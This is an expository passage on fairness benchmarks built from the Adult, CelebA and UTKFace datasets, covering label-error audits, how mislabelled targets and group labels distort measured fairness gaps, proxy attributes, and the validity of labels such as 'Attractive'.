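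Citro (2024), in *Challenges in Measuring Household Income and Poverty*, compares the survey's totals with independent benchmarks. The survey's wage total was 97% of the benchmark in 1990 and 102% in 1996. Its total for self-employment income was only 67% and 53%, and its total for dividends was 31% and 59%. Adult's labels are therefore probably more reliable for employees than for people who run their own business. A shop owner who made $60,000 but reported $40,000 has a negative label, so a classifier that correctly predicted a high income would be marked wrong. Totals can also hide individual errors, because overstatements and understatements cancel out. If under-reporting is more common in one group than in another, it also changes the base-rate gap.

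Top-coding is less serious. To protect people's privacy, the Census Bureau capped capital gains at $99,999, so Adult's "capital-gain" column does not distinguish between gains above that amount. The bureau also alters very high incomes, but this should rarely change the label, since those incomes are far above $50,000.

Some people in Adult live in the same household, but the dataset doesn't record which ones. A random split can put a husband in the training data and his wife in the test data. The training and test records are then not fully independent, though this problem is milder than having photographs of the same person in both.

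Some of the categories are also outdated. Adult puts Asian people and Pacific Islanders into one racial group. Its list of countries in the UCI Machine Learning Repository includes Yugoslavia and two entries that read only "South" and "Hong".

In other ways, the survey gives Adult advantages over both face datasets. The U.S. Census Bureau chose households by probability sampling, in which chance decides who is included, and its sample covered 1,973 counties and independent cities, with some in every state. CelebA and UTKFace contain whatever photographs their creators could find. Adult's respondents, unlike the people in UTKFace, also reported their own race and sex, although they had to choose from the categories offered. Because the bureau documented its survey thoroughly, researchers 27 years later could still work out what most of Adult's columns meant.

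Even so, Adult's raw percentages are not estimates for the US workforce. The bureau deliberately added 2,500 Hispanic households to the March sample, and it uses survey weights to correct for choices like this. A fairness test normally counts every record equally, so it measures the gap among the people in the file. To estimate the gap for American workers in 1994, a researcher would have to weight the records by "fnlwgt", which is that column's one proper use.

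## Label errors in CelebA and UTKFace

Anyone can check a photograph's label by looking at the picture, whereas nobody can go back to the people in Adult and ask again what they earned. Several groups of researchers have checked CelebA's labels this way and found errors, known as label noise, in both the target labels and the sensitive attributes. There is hardly any comparable evidence for UTKFace.

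### Checking CelebA's labels

Wu, Bezold and colleagues made the most detailed check in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*. To measure how far people agree about the attributes, they had two annotators independently label all 40 in 1,000 random photographs cropped to the face.

They also looked for photographs that appear in CelebA twice, perhaps with different brightness or compression, since both copies should have the same labels. They used face recognition software to find very similar pictures of the same person, then discarded by hand any pair in which the face differed, for example because the mouth was open in only one picture. This left 5,068 pairs.

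Finally, they audited the 12 attributes on which the two annotators had agreed at least 95% of the time. For each one, two people checked at least 500 photographs that CelebA labels "true" and at least 500 that it labels "false", and reconsidered their disagreements until they reached a consensus.

| Attribute | Annotators disagreed (of 1,000 photographs) | Duplicates conflicted (of 5,068 pairs) | "True" labels that were wrong | "False" labels that were wrong |
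|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 3 | 10 | 3% | 0.43% |
| Mouth slightly open | 17 | 178 | 1.6% | 20.9% |
| Bald | 18 | 25 | 43.4% | 0.41% |
| Male | 23 | 12 | 4.2% | 0.18% |
| No beard | 34 | 119 | 1.2% | 39.2% |
| Wearing necklace | 49 | 316 | 55.8% | 5.4% |
| Smiling | 141 | 196 | Not audited | Not audited |
| Young | 169 | 190 | Not audited | Not audited |
| Wavy hair | 299 | 441 | Not audited | Not audited |
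| Attractive | 377 | 482 | Not audited | Not audited |
| Pointy nose | 490 | 860 | Not audited | Not audited |
| High cheekbones | 512 | 343 | Not audited | Not audited |

The table gives an estimated error rate for "Male", the usual sensitive attribute, but not for "Attractive", "Smiling" and "Wavy Hair", because people disagree about those three too often for an auditor to say which labels are wrong. These gaps matter for fairness research because researchers often use the three attributes as targets.

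The two annotators agreed about "Attractive" on 62% of the photographs, yet the system that Liu and colleagues built in 2014 matched 81% of CelebA's own "Attractive" labels. For "Smiling", the annotators agreed on 86% of the photographs and the system matched 92% of the labels. The most likely explanation is that the system learned how the labelling company's staff judged faces, which is a narrower skill than recognising an attractive face or a smile.

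Only about 3% of the photographs in the duplicate pairs have the label "Bald", so a random thousand would contain about 30, and 18 disagreements for that label is a lot. The 512 disagreements about high cheekbones are about as many as two people tossing coins would produce, but they could also come from two careful annotators with different standards. If one annotator saw high cheekbones in 80% of faces and the other in 30%, they would disagree on at least half of the faces.

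To compare common and rare attributes fairly, the researchers divided the number of conflicts between duplicates by the number that random labelling would produce. In the pairs, 56% of the photographs are labelled "Attractive", so random labels with that frequency would conflict in about 2,500 pairs. The actual labels conflict in 482, or 19% of that number. The ratio is 0.5% for "Male", 8% for "Smiling" and 42% for "Pointy Nose".

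### Errors that appear on both copies

Comparing duplicates gives only a minimum number of errors. When two copies of a photograph have different labels, one label must be wrong, but when the labels match, both could be wrong. For "mouth slightly open", the 178 conflicts mean that at least 1.8% of the labels on those photographs are wrong. The audit's error rates imply that about 12% of all labels for this attribute are wrong.

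If the labellers had made those errors at random, separately for each copy, nearly 1,000 of the 5,068 pairs would conflict. The actual number is much lower, which suggests that most of the errors are systematic and that something about the picture led the labellers to the same wrong answer twice. "High Cheekbones" is similar, in that two new annotators could not agree on it but CelebA's labels mostly match between copies. One person may have labelled both copies, or the company may have given its staff a rule. Outsiders can't tell, and Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, still note that the documentation reveals little about who assigned the labels and how consistently.

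### Why the errors are lopsided

The auditors calculated each percentage as a share of the photographs with a given label. They judged that 43.4% of the photographs labelled "bald" showed someone who was not bald, but that only 0.41% of those labelled "not bald" showed someone who was.

Much of this imbalance arises because one value of an attribute is rarer than the other. Suppose 200 people in 10,000 are bald, and labellers recognise all of them but also wrongly mark 1% of the other 9,800 as bald. Then 98 of the 298 "bald" labels, about a third, are wrong, even though the labellers classified about 99% of the people correctly. In 11 of the 12 audited attributes, the less common value had the higher error rate. One of these is "No Beard", where the less common value is "false" and 39.2% of the "false" labels were wrong.

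"Mouth slightly open" is the exception, and the paper gives contradictory error rates for it. According to the abstract, about 20% of the "true" labels and 2% of the "false" labels are wrong, but the results table and the section on cleaning the labels give 20.9% for the "false" labels and 1.6% for the "true" ones. The table is almost certainly right, because when Wu and colleagues corrected this attribute across the whole dataset, the number of "true" labels rose from 97,942 to 127,932 and the number of "false" labels fell by about 31,000.

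That correction changed nearly 30% of the "false" labels, more than the audit's estimate of 20.9%. Part of the reason may be how the researchers defined an open mouth. Before correcting the labels, they wrote rules for awkward cases, deciding, for example, that a mouth closed around a cigarette or straw counts as open. Whether the original labels for such pictures were "errors" depends on a rule that the labellers may never have had.

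Other error rates in the audit also depend on how the auditors worked. They saw only the cropped face and counted a necklace as present only if it was visible there. They rejected 55.8% of the "necklace" labels, but many of those may have been correct if the original labellers saw the whole photograph.

Other teams have reported errors per photograph instead of per attribute. *A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset* (2022) estimates that at least a third of the photographs have one or more wrong labels. A figure like this is weak evidence of the error rate for any single target, because each photograph has 40 labels. If every label had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, 33% of photographs would have at least one error.

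In *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022), Thyagarajan, Snorrason and colleagues checked 100 random CelebA photographs by hand, considering only a few attributes, including "Smiling" and "No Beard". They work for Cleanlab, which sells tools for finding label errors. They found errors in 15 of the photographs and concluded that about 30,000 in the whole dataset are mislabelled. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19,000 to 47,000.

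An earlier check found the same kind of imbalance as the audit. In *MAAD-Face* (2020), which introduced a competing set of face labels, three people examined 50 positive and 50 negative photographs for each CelebA attribute. The errors tended to be among the positives.

### Wrong names and repeated pictures

CelebA's identity labels also contain errors. Dooley, Downing and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition*, manually checked photographs from CelebA and another celebrity dataset, Labeled Faces in the Wild. In CelebA, they found photographs of two different people, Zoë Lister and Zoe Lister-Jones, under one name. They also found people whose photographs were split between two spellings of their name, almost exclusively people with non-Western names.

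Listing one person as two is the more harmful mistake for a fairness test. CelebA's official split is meant to stop a model from doing well by recognising people, but someone listed under two spellings can appear in both the training and the test data. If this mostly happens to people with non-Western names, it inflates scores more for some groups than for others.

Identity errors probably affect only a small share of CelebA. An earlier project to clean the identity labels removed about 5,100 photographs, or 2.5% of the dataset. Wu and colleagues then checked 100 people in the original data and found a few errors that remained in the cleaned version.

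The duplicates they found are a lesser problem. Both copies have the same name, so the official split puts them in the same part of the data. A repeated test photograph counts twice in the score, and the test set is slightly less varied than one of the same size without duplicates. Splitting CelebA at random instead would put copies of some test photographs in the training data.

Labels that should stay the same also vary between photographs of one person. Liu and Guo (2018), in *Attributes in Multiple Facial Images*, found such inconsistencies among the 1,000 people in the test data. To correct the labels, they predicted attributes such as gender from several photographs of each person and used the most confident predictions. This method depends on the photographs being labelled with the right names, and it cannot work for attributes that change between photographs, such as a smile.

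### Where UTKFace's labels came from

AICIP says in one sentence that the DEX algorithm estimated age, gender and race and that a person then checked the results. This doesn't match the published version of DEX. *IMDB-WIKI*, the web page where Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool released DEX, lists models for age and gender but none for race. The age models have 101 possible outputs, from 0 to 100, but the ages in UTKFace run up to 116. Either AICIP used a version of DEX that its creators didn't publish, or the race labels and the highest ages came from somewhere else.

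The 2017 paper behind UTKFace gives yet another account. Zhang and colleagues got the age and gender labels for their downloaded photographs from captions or from an age estimator, and they cite an estimator made by different researchers from those behind DEX. AICIP may have relabelled everything before releasing the larger dataset, but it doesn't explain the discrepancy.

The labels used to train DEX were uncertain too. Rothe and colleagues downloaded photographs of actors from the film website IMDb and calculated each age from the actor's date of birth and the date of the picture. They assumed that a photograph with a single face showed the right actor. They warn that they cannot guarantee the ages are accurate, partly because many of the pictures are stills from films that took years to make.

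The human check probably caught the worst mistakes, such as a toddler labelled 40, but hardly anyone can tell from a photograph that a person labelled 31 is really 28. That error changes the target label in the task that Sakata and Fukuchi use, which is to predict whether someone is 30 or older. Errors of a few years will therefore affect this task mainly among people in their late twenties and early thirties, and they will bias a comparison between men and women if DEX tends to overestimate age for one sex.

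No published audit appears to give an error rate for UTKFace. *Towards Reducing Bias in Gender Classification* (2019) reports correcting "a few wrongly labelled images" by hand, but does not give a count or explain how they were found. *Are Commercial Face Detection Models as Biased as Academic Models?* (2022) uses UTKFace's age and gender labels, which it calls "perceived", but rejects its ethnicity labels because they did not follow any framework for race, ethnicity or skin type that the paper considered acceptable.

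An audit for label errors needs a correct answer to compare with each label, but Fabris and colleagues point out that race labels taken from photographs record only how the annotator perceived the person. A new annotator could show whether UTKFace's race labels are repeatable, but only the people in the photographs could say how they identify.

### How wrong target labels create a gap

A few percent of wrong labels can distort comparisons between groups, even when the classifier is wrong 10% of the time.

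A researcher can only calculate a true positive rate from the recorded labels, and some of those are wrong. Let p be the share of a group's recorded positives that are truly positive. Assume for now that the classifier treats a wrongly labelled person like anyone else with the same true label in the same group. It then says yes to the truly positive people at its true positive rate and to the others at its false positive rate, so

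measured TPR = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

Take a classifier with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups, so that both its equal opportunity gap and its equalized odds gap are zero. If 98% of group A's positive labels are right but only 80% of group B's are, the measured rates are

- Group A: 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 88.4%
- Group B: 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 74.0%

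The test shows an equal opportunity gap of 14.4 points that does not exist. Whenever two groups have the same true rates, the false gap equals the difference in p multiplied by (TPR − FPR), so it grows as the classifier improves. Here, a perfect classifier would appear to have a gap of 18 points, and one that guesses at random would appear to have none.

Wrong labels can also hide a real gap between groups. Suppose the true positive rate is 90% in group A and 80% in group B, with a false positive rate of 10% in both. If 85% of A's positive labels and 97% of B's are correct, the measured true positive rates are 78.0% and 77.9%, so a 10-point gap shrinks to 0.1 points.

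This can happen even when labellers are equally careful with both groups. Suppose they mislabel 5% of people at random in two groups of 1,000, with base rates of 30% and 10%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 300 | 100 |
| Of these, recorded as positive | 285 | 95 |
| Truly negative but recorded as positive | 35 | 45 |
| Share of recorded positives that are right (p) | 89.1% | 67.9% |
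| True positive rate | 90% | 90% |
| Measured true positive rate | 81.3% | 64.3% |

In this example, a false gap of 17 points appears even though the labellers were equally careful with both groups. Group B has more people without the attribute who can be mislabelled as having it, and fewer people who do have it, so errors make up a larger share of its positive labels. This matters for most fairness benchmarks, because researchers choose datasets in which base rates differ between groups. The same error rate has a smaller effect on a common attribute, such as CelebA's "Attractive", than it does here.

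The false positive rate changes in the same way. Let q be the share of recorded negatives that are truly positive:

measured FPR = q × TPR + (1 − q) × FPR.

For "mouth slightly open", q is about 0.209, so the measured false positive rate of this classifier would be 26.7% instead of 10%. A researcher would need separate values of q for men and women to calculate the effect on an equalized odds gap, but the audit does not break down its error rates by sex.

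Wrong target labels in the test data do not affect the demographic parity gap, because the gap is calculated only from the predictions and the groups. Wrong labels in the training data can affect it, because they change what the classifier learns and therefore its predictions.

### Errors in who belongs to which group

The demographic parity gap does depend on the sensitive attribute. Suppose that a share a of the people recorded in group A really belong there, and a share b of those recorded in group B. If the classifier says yes to a share r(A) of the people truly in group A and r(B) of those truly in group B, and mistakes about group membership are random, then

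- measured rate in A = a × r(A) + (1 − a) × r(B)
- measured rate in B = (1 − b) × r(A) + b × r(B)

Subtracting one from the other gives

measured gap = (a + b − 1) × true gap.

Random errors in the sensitive attribute make a classifier look fairer than it is, because each recorded group contains some members of the other and the measured gap between them shrinks. The errors multiply the true gap by a factor that is 1 when every group label is right and falls towards 0 as the labels approach coin tosses. A negative factor would mean the labels were wrong so often that the groups had effectively swapped names.

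Errors in CelebA's "Male" labels have only a slight effect on measured gaps. The audit found that 95.8% of the "true" labels and 99.8% of the "false" ones were right, so if the errors are random, the measured gap is about 0.956 times the real one. Shkabrii and colleagues' baseline model had a measured gap of 52.8 points on "Attractive". On the same assumption, the real gap would be about 55 points.

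Label errors can be more common in other datasets. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) found that several AI models disagreed with 10% to 13% of the human gender labels in FACET, a dataset of photographs of people. After examining the disagreements, it estimated that about 10% of the labels were wrong. If 10% of the labels in each group were wrong, the multiplier would be 0.8, and a true gap of 20.5 points would appear as 16.4. Nobody has published the figures needed for this calculation for UTKFace.

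Real errors in group labels are unlikely to be random. In a hypothetical sample, a classifier calls 500 of 1,000 women and 300 of 1,000 men attractive. The labellers record 100 short-haired women as men, and the classifier calls only 10 of these women attractive. The classifier's rate is then 54.4% (490 of 900) for people recorded as women and 28.2% (310 of 1,100) for people recorded as men. The measured gap is 26 percentage points, but the true gap is 20. The errors enlarge the gap because short hair both misled the labellers and influenced the classifier.

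### When the model learns the errors

The formulas for target labels assume that a classifier's predictions do not depend on the labellers' mistakes. This is reasonable if the mistakes are accidental slips unrelated to what the picture shows, but not if labellers tend to mislabel certain kinds of pictures, because a model trained on their labels can learn to make the same mistakes.

Wu and colleagues tested this with the "mouth slightly open" label. They trained four different neural networks on the original labels and on the corrected ones, and tested each version against both sets of labels.

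| Labels used for training | Tested on original labels | Tested on corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0–94.2% | 85.2–86.0% |
| Corrected | 85.3–86.1% | 95.2–95.5% |

The corrections changed at least 15% of the labels, so a model that always gave the corrected answer would match at most about 85% of the original labels. The models trained on the original labels matched 94% of them, so they must have reproduced many of the errors. If 15% of the test labels also changed, these models gave the original answer on roughly four out of five of the photographs whose labels changed. A map of which parts of the picture influenced one of the networks supports this, because the network focused on the mouth when trained on the corrected labels but had no clear focus there when trained on the original labels.

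Thyagarajan and colleagues found the opposite pattern with artificial data to which they added random label errors. In their smaller datasets, one type of model trained on noisy labels averaged 81% accuracy against noisy test labels and 88% against the true ones. Noisy test labels understate a model's accuracy when the errors are random, because the model can't learn them from the features, and overstate it when the model has learned systematic errors.

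Label errors that a classifier learns also affect the equal opportunity gap differently. Suppose each group has 100 truly positive people. The labels for group A are all correct, but the labellers recorded 20 of the positives in group B as negative. A classifier trained on labels with this pattern predicts positive for 90% of the recorded positives in each group, but for only 10% of the 20 mislabelled people.

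| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded positives found | 90 of 100 | 72 of 80 |
| Measured true positive rate | 90% | 90% |
| Mislabelled positives found | None to find | 2 of 20 |
| Actual true positive rate | 90% | 74% |

The gap measured on the benchmark is zero, but the real gap is 16 points. The classifier looks fair because it repeats the errors in the labels used to score it. Independent errors had the opposite effect and made a fair classifier look unfair.

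A researcher therefore can't correct a published gap by putting audited error rates into a formula, unless there is reason to think the model has not learned the errors. It is safer to relabel a random sample of test photographs from each group and score the model against the new labels. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* calls cleaning only the test labels "counter-productive" because the scores fall so sharply. That is true if the aim is to produce a good model, but the lower score is a more accurate measure of how good the model is.

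Errors that a classifier has learned are also hard to find automatically. Speth and Hand developed an automatic method for finding label errors in CelebA in *Automated Label Noise Identification for Facial Attribute Recognition*. Thyagarajan and colleagues later trained a classifier on CelebA and ranked the photographs by how strongly its predictions contradicted their labels. They found errors in 67 of the top 100, compared with 15 of 100 chosen at random. Ranking by disagreement saves a lot of checking, but where the classifier has learned the labellers' mistake, its prediction matches the wrong label and the photograph ends up near the bottom of the list.

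### Training a fair classifier on faulty labels

If researchers know roughly how the labels went wrong, they can allow for it during training. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet et al., 2025) does this with ProbLog, a programming language for logical rules that hold with a given probability. The user describes how a true label turns into a recorded one. For two groups and a yes-or-no label, this takes four numbers. Each group needs the chance that a label that should be positive is recorded as negative, and the chance of the reverse.

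A neural network then predicts the true label, and the rules convert this into a prediction of the recorded label. Suppose labellers record 20% of group B's positives as negative and make no other mistakes. If the network gives someone in group B a 90% chance of being truly positive, the rules give a 72% chance of a positive label. Training compares the 72% with the label in the data. A negative label therefore penalizes the network less, so it can keep predicting that such people are probably positive. After training, the researchers remove the rules and use the network's own predictions.

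Unlike most fairness methods, ProbLog4Fairness does not try to shrink any gap between groups. Adriaensen and colleagues tested it on artificial data to which they had added bias, comparing it with a pre-processing method that swaps some training labels and a post-processing method that enforces equal rates of positive predictions. When the true base rates differed between groups, those two methods still pushed the difference between groups to zero. ProbLog4Fairness removed only the part of the difference that came from biased labels, and its results came close to those of a network trained on the true labels.

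The researchers also tested the method on real human bias. In an earlier experiment, annotators had guessed which of 856 students passed an exam, after being primed in a way that biased them against the male students. ProbLog4Fairness had a better F1 score than the other fairness methods when scored against the students' actual results (F1 combines the share of positives a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right). The other methods appeared better when scored against the annotators' guesses, so someone with only those biased labels would have chosen the wrong method.

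The CelebA experiment with ProbLog4Fairness used the corrected "mouth slightly open" labels as the truth. Errors in the original labels were related to three other attributes, "Smiling", "High Cheekbones" and "Blurry", which served as the groups. Training on the corrected labels improved the F1 score by about 10% compared with training on the original ones. ProbLog4Fairness, trained on the original labels, achieved part of that improvement. It did much better when its rules covered all three attributes than when they covered only one, which suggests that a researcher who models errors by sex alone could miss most of the problem.

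The method's main weakness is that someone has to supply the four error rates. Small mistakes in these rates did little harm in the artificial data, but the network can't learn them from the recorded labels, because different combinations of error rates and classifiers fit those labels equally well. The rates have to come from outside knowledge or from a sample with both original and correct labels, which may be small. In the student data, only 67 girls and 82 boys had failed the exam, so the estimates of how often annotators passed a failing student were uncertain.

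Wu and colleagues' corrections provide a sample for estimating the error rate of the "mouth slightly open" labels. An error rate can't be estimated for "Attractive" because it has no correct label, and two annotators disagreed on more than a third of the photographs.

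## Proxy attributes

Researchers use the word "proxy" for two problems that would remain even if every wrong label were corrected. A proxy attribute can be a feature that reveals a person's group, which lets a model treat groups differently even without a column for the group. It can also be a label used in place of something nobody measured, such as an annotator's impression of a photograph used in place of the person's gender.

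### Why deleting the sex column does not hide sex

Deleting the sex column from Adult before training does not stop a classifier from treating men and women differently, because the "relationship" column still includes the values "Husband" and "Wife". *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) calculated how many of the people with each value in Adult belong to a given group.

| Column and value | People | Group | Share of these people in the group | Share of all people in the group |
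|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship: husband | 19,716 | Men | 100.0% | 66.8% |
| Relationship: wife | 2,331 | Women | 99.9% | 33.2% |
| Marital status: married to a civilian | 22,379 | Men | 88.9% | 66.8% |
| Occupation: private household service | 242 | Women | 94.2% | 33.2% |
| Native country: Haiti | 75 | Black people | 96.0% | 9.6% |
| Native country: China | 122 | Asian-Pacific Islanders | 97.5% | 3.1% |

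The values "Husband" and "Wife" together reveal the sex of 45% of the people in Adult. Husbands make up 60.4% of the men and almost none of the women. A classifier trained without the sex column that selects 40% of husbands and 10% of everyone else would select 28.1% of men and 10% of women, a demographic parity gap of 18 points.

Deleting "relationship" as well leaves weaker clues that a model can combine. Men outnumber women in Adult by two to one overall and by eight to one among married people, so being married multiplies the odds that someone is a man by four. Le Quy and colleagues found about seven men for every woman among people who work more than 40 hours a week, which multiplies the odds by 3.5. If these two clues were independent within each sex, the odds for a married person with long hours would be 2 × 4 × 3.5 = 28 to one, or 97%. They probably aren't independent, so the real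 figure will differ, but a model can learn such combinations from the data. Sharma notes that testing one column at a time can miss them.

Some researchers therefore keep protected attributes in the data. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) keeps sex and race among Adult's features because removing them "rarely prevents proxy discrimination" and keeping them lets researchers see how a model uses them.

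### Measuring how predictable the group is

To measure how much the other features reveal about the sensitive attribute, researchers train a second model to predict it from them. They often report the model's AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen member of the group higher than a randomly chosen non-member, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means the scores separate the groups perfectly.

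For a single yes-or-no feature, the calculation is simple:

AUC = 0.5 + ½ × (share of the group with the feature − share of everyone else with it).

"Husband" therefore has an AUC of 0.5 + ½ × 0.604 = 0.80 for predicting sex, which matches Sharma's figure. Adding "Wife" raises the AUC to about 0.83.

*Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) reports lower AUCs on Adult, from 0.70 to 0.77 for three methods. Those methods face a harder problem because they treat the sensitive attribute as hidden and have to infer it. An ordinary second model trained on records that include the attribute should do better, at least for sex, given how well "Husband" alone predicts it. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) measured how predictable the group was for 136 combinations of dataset and sensitive attributes, and found that this predictability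 helps explain how fairness methods perform.

An AUC averages over everyone, so it can miss a feature that exposes only a few people. In Adult, 97.5% of people from China are Asian-Pacific Islanders, but there are so few of them that being from China has an AUC of just 0.53 for identifying the group. Sharma's test is instead based on the most revealing value in each column. It flags a value that multiplies the odds of belonging to a group by at least a chosen factor, which is 19 in the Adult experiment. The odds that someone in Adult is a woman are 0.332/0.668, or about 0.5. Multiplying by 19 gives 9.4, so the test flags any value for which at least 90.4% of people are women. "Wife" and private household service both qualify. Sharma works for the lender Upstart, which funded the research and has patents pending on the method, but anyone with a copy of Adult can repeat the counts.

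A high AUC shows that a classifier could work out someone's group, but not that it does. Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness*, used a second model to look for signs that it does:

1. Train an income classifier without the sensitive attributes, and a second model that predicts sex from the same features.
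2. For each person the classifier rejects, search for small changes to the features that would turn the answer into a yes.
3. Ask the second model to guess the sex of the altered profile.

If the changes that get a woman accepted also make the second model classify her as a man, the classifier probably favours features typical of men. Cornacchia and colleagues concluded that models trained without sensitive attributes are often still biased. But their measure can't show whether a feature is fair to use. Longer working hours, for example, make a profile look more male, but they also tend to raise income.

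Researchers hesitate to delete every revealing feature. Le Quy and colleagues warn that doing so could drastically reduce the data's usefulness. Sharma deleted only education from 2018 census data for California. In that data, people without a high-school diploma were about 2.5 times as likely as average to belong to the category "some other race". The AUC for predicting income fell from 0.896 to 0.887. This loss is small, but deleting more columns could increase it.

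### Makeup, beards and pixels

CelebA's other attributes reveal the "Male" label at least as clearly. *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019) lists the share of women among photographs with each attribute.

| Attribute | Share of photographs showing women |
|---|---|
| Heavy Makeup | 100% |
| Wearing Lipstick | 99% |
| Blond Hair | 94% |
| Attractive | 77% |
| Smiling | 65% |
| Bags Under Eyes | 29% |
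| Big Nose | 25% |
| Mustache, Goatee or Sideburns | 0% |

Park and He report correlations with "Male" of −0.79 for lipstick and −0.67 for heavy makeup, where −1 means the two labels are always opposites. With the shares above, these correlations imply that about 81% of the women and 1% of the men have the lipstick label. Lipstick alone therefore has an AUC of about 0.90, and the same calculation gives about 0.83 for heavy makeup.

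Most image classifiers take only the photograph as input, not the attribute columns, so there is no sex column to delete, and makeup or a beard is visible in the photograph itself. *Understanding Beauty via Deep Facial Features* (2019) reports a model that predicted "Male" from CelebA's photographs with 96.5% accuracy. Always answering "female" would have been right about 58% of the time.

There seems to be no published AUC of this kind for UTKFace. Its groups should still be easy to predict if, as AICIP says, an algorithm estimated the labels from the photographs, because a model that predicts those labels is partly learning to copy the algorithm.

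### Leaving out "Heavy Makeup"

Some attributes correlate so strongly with a sensitive attribute that researchers avoid using them as targets. In *SHASAM*, Majee and Iyer (2026) tested a fairness method on CelebA with "Male" and "Young" as the sensitive attributes. They looked for the target attributes most strongly correlated with these two, but manually excluded any that were "extremely correlated", such as "Heavy Makeup". They kept "Attractive", "Big Nose" and "Bags Under Eyes".

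The exclusion makes statistical sense. The correlation implies that about 38% of CelebA's photographs have the "Heavy Makeup" label, or 7,600 in a typical test set of 20,000. Women's share of these rounds to 100%, so fewer than 40 can show men. With so few men, a true positive rate near 50% would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±16 percentage points. The base rates for women and men would also differ by about 66 points, so no method could achieve demographic parity without making many errors.

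But choosing targets this way also affects how hard the test is. A strongly correlated target gives the baseline model a large gap for a fairness method to reduce. Dropping the most extreme targets removes the cases where the target and the group are hardest to separate, so a good result is little evidence of how the method would perform on them.

Majee and Iyer don't say how strong a correlation has to be before they exclude an attribute, and other researchers make different choices. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* uses "Blond Hair" as a target with gender as the sensitive attribute, although only 6% of the photographs with that label show men. Its other CelebA target is "Smiling", which *CAT* (2022) classes as an unbiased attribute because models showed little bias on it. *CAT* puts "Attractive" in its feminine category, along with lipstick and earrings. An average over several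 CelebA targets depends heavily on which kinds of attribute it includes.

Excluding "Heavy Makeup" as a target doesn't take makeup out of the photographs either. A model that predicts "Attractive" can still use it.

### Labels that stand in for something else

The "Male" label records how someone classified a face, which Park and He distinguish from both biological sex and the gender a person identifies with. Dooley and colleagues tried to record something closer to gender identity for 2,545 celebrities from CelebA and Labeled Faces in the Wild. They looked for each person's public comments about their gender and for the pronouns the person used, and judged from appearance only when they found neither. The resulting data still included nobody outside the two usual categories. The approach also depends on fame, so it would not work for the mostly unidentified people in UTKFace.

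UTKFace's race labels have the same limitation. When Majee and Iyer reduce them to Caucasian and non-Caucasian, a gap of zero means that the model performs equally well for people who look white to the labeller and people who don't. That is the right comparison for some purposes, because a security guard who discriminates, for example, reacts to how people look without knowing how they identify. The labels are a poor guide to people whose appearance and identity differ, because the dataset doesn't show who those people are.

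Adult's respondents reported their own sex and race, but its target label, whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, is also a proxy. Le Quy and colleagues list Adult under finance, next to datasets about credit, and Sharma says it mirrors the settings lenders face. But earning that much is not the same as repaying a loan, and it isn't clear that a person would want a positive prediction. A high predicted income might lead a bank to offer someone more credit, but it might also lead a charity to refuse them a grant.

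"Attractive" is the weakest of these labels, since it records only the annotators' taste. *Fairness GAN* acknowledges that others have raised concerns about it, but treats it as a decision "just like a hiring decision". The comparison fails because later events can provide evidence that an employer made a mistake, such as a rejected applicant doing well in the same job elsewhere, but they can't show that an annotator was wrong about who is attractive.

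### Why agreement does not make a label valid

When annotators agree on a label, it is reliable, meaning that other people would probably assign it again. A label is valid if it measures what its name suggests. Disagreement is evidence against validity, because at least one annotator must be measuring something else. Agreement is much weaker evidence for validity, because annotators may all rely on the same misleading cue. If they all take long hair and lipstick as signs of a woman, they will all mislabel a man who has both. Wu and colleagues' two annotators disagreed about "Male" on only 2% of photographs, so people read these faces in much the same way, but the celebrities themselves might not always agree with the annotators.

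The label "Attractive" would still be a problem if annotators agreed on it more often. Park and He sorted CelebA's other 39 attributes into seven clusters of traits that tend to occur together, and assigned each photograph to the cluster it matched best. One cluster includes youth, makeup, jewellery and smiling, and another includes facial hair, grey hair, baldness, a double chin and neckties. The researchers estimated how likely a photograph in each cluster was to be labelled "Attractive".

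| | Youth and makeup cluster | Ageing and facial hair cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 75% | 6% |
| Men | 28% | 10% |

The odds of the label are about 47 times lower in the second cluster for women, but only 3.6 times lower for men. Park and He consider this consistent with a double standard, in which looking older or less feminine counts more heavily against women. The comparison is rough, because few women are in the second cluster and the photographs within a cluster can differ a lot. For example, a man might be there for his goatee and a woman for her grey hair. If the annotators did share a double standard, the labels would reflect it even if the annotators agreed on every photograph.

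### What a gap on "Attractive" measures

Models can learn the taste reflected in CelebA's "Attractive" label quite well. Park and He predicted the label from the other 39 labels, without the photographs, and got 79% accuracy and an AUC of 0.88. Youth, lipstick and heavy makeup generally raised the predicted chance of being labeled "Attractive", and "Male" lowered it.

A serious objection to using "Attractive" in fairness tests is that there is no correct proportion of men to call attractive. Shkabrii and colleagues measured a 52.8-point demographic parity gap for their baseline model, and 40 of those points match the base-rate gap in the annotators' labels. A method that reduces the gap to zero has to depart from those labels on many faces, and nobody can say whether its answers are fairer. Equalized odds doesn't help much, since a gap of zero would mean only that the model predicts the annotators'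 taste equally well for both sexes.

Defenders of the test can reply that it doesn't need a meaningful label. To find out whether a method can remove an association between a target and a group, researchers need a strong association that an ordinary model will learn, and "Attractive" provides one. The label also separates methods clearly. In Majee and Iyer's experiments with one type of network, ordinary training gave an equalized odds gap of 27.8 between men and women. The fairness methods they compared had gaps between 5.5 and 24.9, while their accuracies were all between 76.9% and 81.3%.

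The reply is right about the narrow claim that a method can weaken an association in a particular dataset. Renaming the label to "Attribute 3" would not change that result. But a researcher who defends the test this way can't also present a smaller gap as progress against unfair standards of beauty.

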